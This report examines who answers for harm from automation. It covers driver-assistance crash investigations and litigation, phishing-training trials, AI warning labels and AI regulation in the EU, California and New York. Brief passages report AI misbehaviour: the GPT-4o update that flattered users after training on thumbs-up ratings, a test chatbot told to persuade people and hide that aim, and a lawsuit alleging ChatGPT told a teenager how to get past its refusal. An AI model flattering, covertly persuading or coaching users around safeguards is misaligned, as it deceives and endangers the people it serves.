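Education's role has shrunk the most. Tingvall's team thought it would be impossible, and even counterproductive, for officials to accept unlimited responsibility for people's lives and then tell the public to behave better. Countries with Vision Zero still teach and test new drivers. Under the Swedish rule, when people break a traffic law because they do not know it, an agency may respond by explaining it, but if people go on breaking it, the agency has to try something else.

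## Who answers for a crash when software is driving?

Under Vision Zero, the people who design cars and roads have to allow for drivers' mistakes, but a person is still driving. In millions of cars, software now does some or all of the driving. The company that writes the software is in much the same position as an AI developer, since it keeps shaping what the product does after it is sold. When one of these cars crashes, investigators have to work out how much of the driving the person in the seat was doing.

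The standards body SAE International sorts automated driving into levels. At Level 2, or driver assistance, the car steers and controls its own speed, but a person must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. Ford's BlueCruise and Tesla's Autopilot are examples. At Level 3, the person may stop watching but must take over when the car alerts them. At Level 4, software does all the driving within set places and conditions, and nobody needs to sit in the driver's seat. Waymo runs Level 4 taxis in several American cities. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Level 3 cars are very rare and that no Level 5 car, which could drive anywhere, exists yet.

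### Why people supervise automation badly

Supervising a car is a much more demanding active measure than fastening a belt. A driver buckles up once per trip but has to supervise every second of it, usually with nothing to do. IIHS warns that the monotony makes it hard for people to stay attentive and that many drivers trust the technology too much. Better software can make this worse, because drivers go longer without having to intervene.

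Airlines have had this problem for decades. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) reviews research showing that pilots generally become less aware of what is happening as automation increases, and that their skills fade without use. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot handed control back to the crew. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring highly automated Airbuses. One of them pulled the nose up, although a stalling aircraft needs its nose lowered. The nose rose so far that the computer rejected its own readings and stopped announcing the stall, so whenever the pilots correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. The plane hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

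Those pilots were professionals with several minutes to respond, whereas a driver may have only a few seconds. According to Elish, Google decided that it could not reasonably solve this "handoff problem" and gave up on building a car that would drive itself until something difficult happened. She notes that automation has made flying much safer overall, and she isn't arguing against it.

### The moral crumple zone

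A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a complex system fails, although they had little control over it. In her account, blaming the nearest human protects the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking, which would probably have stopped the car in time. Within days the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors never charged the company, and the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

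The safety driver bore some blame, since police believed she had been streaming a television programme. But Uber had given her a job that research suggested people would do badly, and it had switched off the device that could have made up for her inattention.

Elish picked well-known cases to illustrate an idea, so they cannot show how often this happens. She also mentions a case in which the press blamed the software. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses after technicians typed commands quickly. The public learned of the overdoses only after months of inquiry, and she suggests that the operator is most likely to be blamed in the first days after a dramatic accident. She writes about public perception, but courts take years and can reach a different conclusion.

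### What investigators found about Autopilot

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in 2021, after Teslas using it hit emergency vehicles stopped on the road. By August 2023 its staff had reviewed 956 crashes in which someone alleged that Autopilot was on, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). The staff set aside 377 because another vehicle was at fault, the evidence was unclear or Autopilot was not fully engaged. The largest remaining group was 211 crashes in which the front of the Tesla hit something in its path, killing 14 people.

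For 109 of these crashes, the investigators could measure how long an attentive driver would have had to see the hazard. It was at least five seconds in 59 crashes, including 19 where it was at least ten. A car at 70 miles per hour covers about 156 metres in five seconds, and an alert driver on a dry road can stop it in roughly 100 metres. Yet in 82 per cent of the 135 incidents with braking data, drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all. In another 111 crashes, drivers had apparently cancelled the automatic steering by accident while the cruise control kept the car moving.

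These drivers had passed Tesla's own attention checks. NHTSA called Tesla an industry outlier because it combined weak checks with software that drivers could use very widely. When drivers tried to steer, Autopilot resisted and then switched its steering off, whereas rival systems paused and resumed. The agency also objected to the name Autopilot, which suggests that the driver is not in control. Other makers use words like "assist".

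There is good evidence that Autopilot's design let drivers stop paying attention, but it does not establish that Autopilot makes driving more dangerous overall. Investigators who look only at crashes never see the trips on which a driver took over in time, and drivers without Autopilot also crash because they aren't looking. NHTSA could not say how often cars crash with Autopilot on, because Tesla largely receives data only on crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags inflate in about 18 per cent of the crashes that police record.

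In December 2023 Tesla recalled every model with Autopilot and conceded that its controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a software update that made alerts larger on some models, monitored drivers more closely just after they turned Autopilot on, and suspended people from using it for a week if they repeatedly ignored warnings. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) records that 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars, almost 99 per cent, had the update by the end of 2025. That is far more than car makers managed in the early 2010s, when owners usually had to visit a dealer.

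A software recall can reach nearly every car and still not fix the fault. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a second inquiry to find out whether Tesla's recall had fixed it. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. It also notes that one part of the remedy was off by default in recalled cars. This part turns off cruise control as well when a driver accidentally cancels the automatic steering. Tesla had made it an active measure, since owners had to find it in a menu and turn it on, and could turn it off again while driving.

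The agency has since moved closer to a recall of Full Self-Driving, a more capable Tesla system that a person must still supervise. In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA (2026) found that the software had either failed to detect that its cameras' view was impaired or warned the driver only just before impact. Electrek, an electric-car news site, reports that 3.2 million vehicles are under review.

### A Florida jury divides the fault

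On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour (Insurance Journal, 2026). It hit a parked Chevrolet, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides and severely injuring her boyfriend.

Tesla argued that the driver, McGee, was solely at fault because he was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrides Autopilot's speed control. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent at fault, according to 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), a Chinese page that relays an Electrek report. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about 43 million dollars of the roughly 130 million in compensation, plus 200 million in punitive damages.

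Larsen's lawsuit against General Motors concerned a car that made a crash more harmful. This jury went further and held a car maker partly responsible for the crash itself, although the driver was plainly careless. Tesla's description of the product was also an issue. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes a 2016 promotional video, later revealed to be staged, with a caption saying that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. A company that advertises this way has a weak case for blaming customers who believe it.

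Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla's appeal is before the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) stresses that the jury found the driver primarily responsible, and argues that Tesla's conduct was not bad enough to justify punitive damages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) objects to a duty to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the verdict or at least cap the punitive damages at three times the compensation. If the cap were based on Tesla's share of the compensation, the punitive damages would fall from $200 million to about $130 million.

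The Chamber's objection has the widest consequences. If makers need only match their competitors, none has to adopt a safer design first, which is how car makers avoided fitting safer steering columns for years. But a jury that sees one terrible crash may overlook the crashes that the software prevented. A Florida senator's bill to limit the liability of companies that make driving software died in committee in March 2026.

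### Britain puts a company in the driver's place

American courts usually settle these questions years after a crash, but Britain's Parliament tried to settle some of them beforehand in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The Act applies only to cars that can drive themselves safely and legally without anyone watching the road in case they need to step in. A minister decides which types of car qualify. For each type that does, a company called the authorised self-driving entity, normally the maker or software developer, has to take legal responsibility for how the car drives.

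Some of these cars will still need a person in the seat for part of a journey. While the car is driving itself, prosecutors cannot charge that person for how it drives, for example if it speeds or runs a red light. The person must still insure the car, stay fit to take over and make sure that children wear belts. If nobody on board is in charge, a licensed operator takes on duties such as dealing with breakdowns. If the car breaks traffic law, regulators can fine the company, order changes or withdraw the authorisation. Companies and their senior managers can commit a crime by hiding safety information or giving false information. Under an earlier law, passed in 2018, injured people claim from the car's insurer, which can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

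This is close to the rule in Vision Zero, but it has legal force. The handoff problem remains, because a car can ask the person to take over, and their immunity ends after a set period. The Act therefore requires the car to give enough warning and to cope safely if nobody responds, so if the person is asleep, the car should stop rather than crash.

The Act gives much less protection to people who use driver assistance. Someone who bent down for a phone in a British Tesla on Autopilot would still be fully liable under criminal law. The main protection for such drivers is a ban on marketing that could make them think an unauthorised car drives itself. In 2025 the government said it aimed to have the whole Act in force in the second half of 2027, so no court has yet tested how well it works.

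Ministers also have to set safety principles under which authorised cars are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This standard is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, asleep or texting.

### How often driverless taxis crash

The largest dataset comes from Waymo itself, which had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Waymo compares its crashes with those human drivers would have had over the same distance on similar streets in the same cities. The counts in the first three rows are calculated from the differences it published.

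| Crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Injury, between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Injury, one vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |

Three crashes is a small number, but chance alone could hardly explain the reduction. Even if Waymo's true long-run figure were nearer nine, the reduction would still be about 85 per cent. The count may be slightly low, because Waymo doesn't class a crash as serious until it has the police report.

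The company does not report deaths separately because its cars have driven too few miles for a useful comparison. At the American average of about one death per 100 million vehicle-miles, human drivers would have had about three deaths over that distance. The figures also exclude motorways, and none of the cities gets much snow.

Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, so the IIHS study is useful. Teoh and colleagues read the reports that companies must file with NHTSA and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Driverless Waymos had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive. Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, but 4 per cent higher in Austin, where it had driven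 few miles. The researchers' judgements were subjective, and the study is only partly independent because it relied on Waymo's mileage figures and largely on its descriptions of crashes. Still, it found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's figure.

Elish worried that cautious driverless cars might cause other people to run into them, and that those people might then be blamed. Waymo's record so far doesn't support this. Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers rear-ended its cars 40 per cent less often per mile than they did human-driven cars.

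A better objection is that robotaxis often drive empty, with nobody inside to be injured. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 52 per cent of the driverless cars in reported crashes were unoccupied, and that this accounts for about 42 per cent of the gap in how often a crash injures someone. Waymo replies that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that set off an airbag fell by as much as injury crashes. That is a good answer for crashes per mile, but passengers get nothing from the empty miles, so a comparison per passenger trip would favour Waymo less.

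None of these comparisons uses the British standard of a careful and competent driver. Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for alert, sober drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive.

The results also don't carry over to other companies. Uber and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, both closed their programmes after a car injured or killed a pedestrian. Waymo's cars have faults too. CBT News, a news site for car dealers, reported in November 2026 that NHTSA was looking into 2,895 Waymos over school bus violations, most of which happened after the company installed a software fix. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but no national rule requires its competitors to do the same, so outsiders can't calculate how often those companies' cars crash.

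## Does training work better for computer and AI users?

Employers have mostly treated phishing as a problem of careless users. In a phishing attack, criminals send an email that seems to come from a trusted source to get someone to click a link and give away a password or download malicious software. Many companies require staff to take an online security course each year. Many also use embedded training, in which staff receive fake phishing emails and anyone who clicks sees a page explaining what they should have noticed.

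Embedded training has some advantages over a driving course. The lesson comes right after the mistake, and an employer can count clicks far more easily than a state can tell whether a lack of lessons caused a crash.

### A trial with 19,789 hospital staff

The best test so far was at UC San Diego Health, a large Californian health system. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) analysed eight months of fake phishing emails sent to 19,789 employees in 2023. The health system had randomly assigned the employees to five groups. In four groups, people who clicked on a link saw a page of tips or an interactive lesson, each either generic or adapted to the email that had fooled them. In the control group, people who clicked saw only an error message.

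Averaged over the ten emails, about 13.8 per cent of the control group clicked, compared with 12.0 per cent of the trained groups. The trial was so large that this gap (1.7 points, calculated from unrounded figures) is unlikely to be due to chance. But the click rate depended far more on which email people received than on whether they had been trained.

| Subject of the email | Clicked, no training | Clicked, range across the four trained groups |
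|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |
| Problem with a login | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3–9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

A small reduction also helps less here than on the roads. A course that prevents one fatal crash saves a life even if other crashes still happen, but a criminal may need only one password to get into a company's systems. Suppose 20 people receive a phishing email of average strength and decide independently whether to click. The chance that at least one clicks is about 95 per cent without training and 92 per cent with it.

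More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24 per cent of them. About a tenth of employees clicked in a typical month, so only about 2 in 100 finished a lesson that month. Voluntary schemes for young British drivers had the same problem.

People who finished an interactive lesson were 19 per cent less likely to click on phishing links in later months than those who opened one and left. The finishers may have been more conscientious. Ho and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because people who completed the static pages did no better than those who left them. But answering every question in a lesson takes more patience than pressing a button under a list of tips, so the two groups of finishers may differ.

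The annual course did no better. Employees who had just taken it clicked about as often as those whose training was more than a year out of date. A permanent benefit wouldn't show up in this comparison, but earlier studies found that gains on security quizzes disappeared within one to five months.

### Trials with larger effects, and worse ones

Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, report a much bigger improvement. They followed more than 1,300 employees at 20 companies in the same European group. Anyone who fell for a fake email had to complete a short course before going back to work, and successful attacks halved within six months.

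Compulsory training may well work better than a page people can close. But the study had no untrained comparison group, and its emails varied as widely as those in San Diego, with between none and 36 per cent of recipients fooled by each one. The study also began in January, and the companies make most staff take holidays in July and August, when fewer people are likely to click on anything. The halving is therefore weak evidence of how much the training helped.

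Training may even do harm. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), a trial covering about 14,000 employees, 801 people in the group offered voluntary training clicked on two or more dangerous emails, compared with 647 in the group without it. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) followed 19,341 university employees for nearly four years. Those who clicked on one fake email clicked on the next 20 per cent of the time, against 9 per cent for everyone else. Most of that gap reflected lasting differences between people, but clicking and then seeing the training page raised the risk of the next click by an estimated 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Since everyone who clicked saw a page, the effect of the lesson could not be separated from that of clicking without any bad consequence. Pages that used emotional language or explained how to report a suspicious email largely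 removed the increase.

Training may help most by getting staff to report more suspicious emails, since a security team that gets an early report can delete the same email from other inboxes. In a trial presented at CERIAS's *2026 Annual Security Symposium* (2026), staff who had interactive training reported phishing 37 per cent more often than untrained staff, although the researchers called the effect modest.

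The San Diego researchers recommend technical measures instead, according to UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*. One is a password manager, which recognises the correct web address and will not fill in a password on a fake site. Another is two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity in addition to the password. Both are more like airbags than driving lessons, because they protect people who have already been fooled, but the researchers' trial did not test either.

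### Secure by Design

In February 2023 Jen Easterly, then director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend American computer networks, gave a speech called *Unsafe at Any CPU Speed*, after Nader's book. According to MeriTalk, a trade news site, she compared blaming users for unsafe technology with blaming bad drivers for crashes in the first half of the twentieth century. *CISA chief Easterly spells out 'secure by design' doctrine* (Mitchell, 2023) reports that she wanted the government to shift responsibility to manufacturers through its purchasing power and changes in liability.

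CISA then launched its Secure by Design programme. With agencies in other countries, it published guidance asking companies to build security into software from the start and turn protections on by default, so that customers do not have to find them in a menu. It also invited companies to sign a pledge.

CISA compared software to cars before seat belts, and credited seat belts, airbags and antilock brakes with saving countless lives. But seat belts relied heavily on laws, and NHTSA did not find that antilock brakes saved lives. CISA also drew its analogy without testing it. The San Diego trial later supported part of CISA's argument by showing how little training achieves, but it did not measure how much safer software would achieve.

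CISA could not rewrite liability law by itself. Jack Cable, who led the programme for two years, had left the agency by the time he spoke at a security conference in 2025. According to *The Product Security Imperative*, Conference Intel's summary of the talk, he said that companies were still shipping kinds of flaw that had been preventable for decades, and he was still calling for liability to move from users to manufacturers. CISA has since archived Easterly's speech with material that "may not reflect current policy or programs". This does not prove that the programme has ended, but the main change she asked for had not happened two years after her speech. Similarly, American cities adopted the goal of Vision Zero without requiring anyone to redesign the streets.

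### Telling people that AI makes mistakes

Chatbots usually carry a short warning that they can make mistakes. The warning is meant to reduce overreliance, which means accepting an AI system's answer when it is wrong. A warning doesn't help if it makes people reject correct answers as often as wrong ones, so researchers try to measure both.

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 medical students three ambiguous cases and then showed them advice, attributed to ChatGPT, that disagreed with their diagnosis. Students who also saw the warning changed 15.9 per cent of their diagnoses, compared with 15.3 per cent for those who did not. The students were already unusually sceptical of the advice, so a warning could change little, and the trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect.

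In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), 400 people answered logic questions and estimated how many beans were in a jar, before and after seeing advice from an AI model that was sometimes wrong. The study tested a disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that left people to work out the final answer. These measures reduced overreliance, but mostly by making people use the advice less, even when it was right. Only the disclaimer helped people choose better when to use the advice, and only on the logic questions.

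Trusting AI too little can do as much harm as trusting it too much. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI advice was right 75 per cent of the time. People overrode the advice in 30.5 per cent of trials, and it was correct in about two-thirds of those. They rejected 39 per cent of the wrong advice and 28 per cent of the right advice, so they were only slightly able to tell the two apart. At most 64 per cent of their decisions can have been correct, compared with 75 per cent if they had always followed the AI. Richer interfaces changed how often people followed the advice but did not make them better at spotting errors.

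*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed this research and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail looked more promising. Sources can help too. In an experiment with 308 people, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found that people relied less on wrong answers when the AI gave sources, while explanations made them rely more on both right and wrong answers. People can check a source, but an explanation can make an answer seem complete. Whether a chatbot gives sources depends on the company that builds it.

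### Labels and persuasion

Labels have not protected people from persuasion any better than warnings have protected them from error. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read messages about public policies. The messages moved their views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Nearly everyone who saw a label saying that an AI or a human expert wrote the message believed the label, but the labels did not significantly change how persuasive the messages were.

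Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested a more informative label. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. It moved their views by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale with no label, and by 13.1 points with a prominent label identifying it as an AI. When people also saw the chatbot's instructions, including its orders to persuade them and to hide that aim, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

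At least 98 per cent of people in every group already knew that they were talking to an AI, so they learned nothing new from the plain label. Television advertisements for seat belts had failed for much the same reason. But people running a campaign to mislead others have no reason to publish its instructions, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that such disclosures should be binding and auditable. They also warn that the disclosures may have less effect as people get used to them.

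Warning people about false information in advance has had little effect either. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) tried to lower people's trust in AI-generated information before they read a misleading article. According to Blanchard and colleagues, people became more sceptical of AI in general, but the article influenced them as much as before. Correcting the article afterwards did help, according to Scimex, but somebody first has to notice that it is false.

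### Courses in using AI

AI literacy courses teach people how the systems work, where they fail and how to check their answers. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) reports on a two-hour workshop for French pupils aged 13 to 15. Two days later, pupils worked on science problems with a chatbot's help. The researchers suggested questions to ask it, some of which left out important details. Pupils from the workshop accepted 51.5 per cent of these incomplete questions, against 66.7 per cent in the comparison group. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59 per cent of the time, against 28 per cent. Their final answers were modestly better.

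These are large changes for two hours of teaching. But classes were assigned to the workshop by timetable rather than at random, and the analysis covers only 116 of the 162 pupils who started. Many of the others had attended the workshop but missed the test. Nobody tested the pupils again, so it is unknown whether the habits lasted longer than two days. The DeKalb students also did better on a road test after their driving course, but they did not crash less.

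Longer training does not seem to protect professionals completely. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan of 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the recommendations, and those doctors scored 14 points lower on average than the others. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. The trial included no untrained doctors, so it cannot show whether they would have done even worse.

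*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with 72 trained doctors, tested a change to what they saw on screen. Half of them saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test, and a red, amber or green signal beside each recommendation, based on ratings by three other AI models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other doctors, with an interval from 1.4 to 13.9. Like a seat belt reminder, the signal prompts people when they need it, and somebody has to build it into the product. It depends on the other models not making the same mistakes as ChatGPT.

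Nearly all of these experiments lasted a single session, so they provide very little evidence about people who use a chatbot every day for a year.

### An update that flattered everyone

Developers can change how a chatbot behaves for everyone at once. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that the update flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

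OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their responses and adjusting the models to produce more of the high-scoring ones. For this update it had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the new score and other changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, so the company released it anyway.

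By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million. None of them had to take a course, read a warning or change a setting to get the older model back. In San Diego, by contrast, about 2 in 100 employees finished a phishing lesson in a typical month.

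The faulty update spread as easily as the fix. It took two days, whereas a badly designed car reaches the roads over months or years, and users' ratings had helped to cause the problem. OpenAI's account includes no figures for how much the flattery changed what people believed or did, so the case shows that a developer can act quickly and widely, but not how much good the action did. Restoring the old version did not cure sycophancy. Experts told Fortune (2025) that it was an industry-wide problem with no easy fix, and that solving it fully would take substantial changes to how companies train their models.

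None of the trials described here compares teaching users with changing the model. A developer could run such a trial, since OpenAI already tests updates on small groups of users. The developer could give one group a lesson in spotting flattery and another a model that flatters less, then check after six months which group makes better decisions.

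## What must frontier AI developers answer for today?

No law requires a developer to run a trial like that. European law comes closest, because it makes developers of the most powerful models test them and reduce the risks they find. California and New York mainly require large developers to publish what they do about safety. Congress has passed no general law on the subject, so American courts have had to work out what a company owes people who say its chatbot harmed them.

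### Europe's rules for models

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. Since August 2025 these companies have had to keep technical documentation, give deployers the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

Developers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. The Act presumes such risk once training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These developers must test their models, including by trying to provoke bad behaviour. They must also reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. An official code of practice explains how to meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, and Meta has refused. A company that follows the code tells regulators within ten days of learning that its model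 was involved in someone's death.

For the first year the EU could do little to a company that ignored these duties. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, which is €600 million for a company with €20 billion in yearly sales. It is too early to judge how strictly the Office will use these powers, because they are four months old and developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line.

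The EU has also amended the Act through the AI Omnibus, a package it adopted in June 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the package postponed the rules on high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027, and to August 2028 where the AI is part of a regulated product. The dates for the duties on general-purpose models did not change. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the AI Office alone now supervises most products that a company builds on its own model. The EU has therefore started enforcing its rules for developers while giving many deployers more time.

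The Act does little to educate users. Its original rule on AI literacy, which took effect in February 2025, required companies that provide or deploy AI to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff understood it. The rule did not require anyone to teach the public, and it carried no specific fine. In November 2025 the Commission proposed moving this duty to governments, which would encourage such training. Chatbots must also tell people that they are talking to an AI. The same plain label made no difference in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, where nearly everyone already knew they were talking to one.

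### California and New York

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, was the first American state law specifically about frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. It took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on those with yearly revenue above $500 million.

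These large developers must publish a safety framework, update it every year and follow it. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model, protect whistleblowers and send summaries of their own risk assessments to the state. Longterm Wiki's *SB 53* gives the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident as 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent.

California's law mostly concerns catastrophes, defined as events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than a billion dollars of damage. If a chatbot contributed to one teenager's death, the company would probably not have to report it in California, though it would under the European code.

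Earlier Californian proposals would have required outside audits and a "kill switch" for some AI systems, but SB 53 requires neither, according to the law firm Steptoe. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to 1 million dollars per violation, according to McGuireWoods (2025). One such penalty is at most 0.2 per cent of yearly revenue for any company subject to all of the law's duties, and far less for the leading ones. A company may worry more about its reputation, or about a plaintiff's lawyer showing a jury that it ignored its own published framework.

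The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, within weeks of the law taking effect, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required. Fortune reported that OpenAI denied breaking the law and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. A company that writes its own rules can write them vaguely, and a regulator would then have to argue about what the company meant.

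The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition that the legislature amend it, and objected that it imposed broad duties without enough detail, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final version, from March 2026, follows California's law and has no such ban.

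Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* records that the amendments adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties to a tenth, leaving them at 1 million dollars for a first violation and 3 million for a later one. New York still goes beyond California in one respect, because a new office in its Department of Financial Services can write additional rules. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody has enforced it yet.

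### What Congress has proposed

A federal law can override state laws, which lawyers call pre-emption. President Donald Trump has tried to limit state AI laws without such a law. His executive order of December 2025 told federal agencies to challenge state laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. An order cannot repeal a state law, so the agencies would have to win in court. Six months later, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were increasingly regulating AI anyway.

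In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft AI bill. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) adds that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice a year, and that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. A safety group complained to Roll Call that the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

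Senate negotiators were working on a stronger version in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government stop the release of unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Another Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act of September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue over defective ones in federal court. None of these has become law, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any that have not passed when a new Congress meets in January 2027.

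The 1966 vehicle safety Act overrode state standards that differed from federal ones, but it replaced them with binding federal standards and left injured people free to sue under common law. Erling Larsen's case against General Motors depended on that right to sue. A pre-emption bill for AI could leave people with less protection than they have now if it overrides state laws and bars lawsuits before federal rules are ready.

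### Lawsuits over chatbots

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege that the company designed GPT-4o to encourage emotional dependence, that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with their son, and that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but nothing ended the conversations. They claim that the product was defectively designed and that the company failed to warn users.

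In its November 2025 reply, OpenAI attributed the harm to Raine's "misuse" and "unauthorized use" of the product. The company's terms of use required users under 18 to have a parent's consent, prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards, and warned against relying on its answers as the only source of truth. OpenAI added that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. The family alleges that the chatbot itself told him he could get past a refusal by saying his questions were for a story.

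General Motors used a similar defence against Larsen, and the Eighth Circuit rejected it because collisions are foreseeable, whoever is at fault. A court could treat teenagers' conversations about suicide the same way. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of its 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations each week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI can hardly call such use unforeseeable, though it may still show that its safeguards were reasonable.

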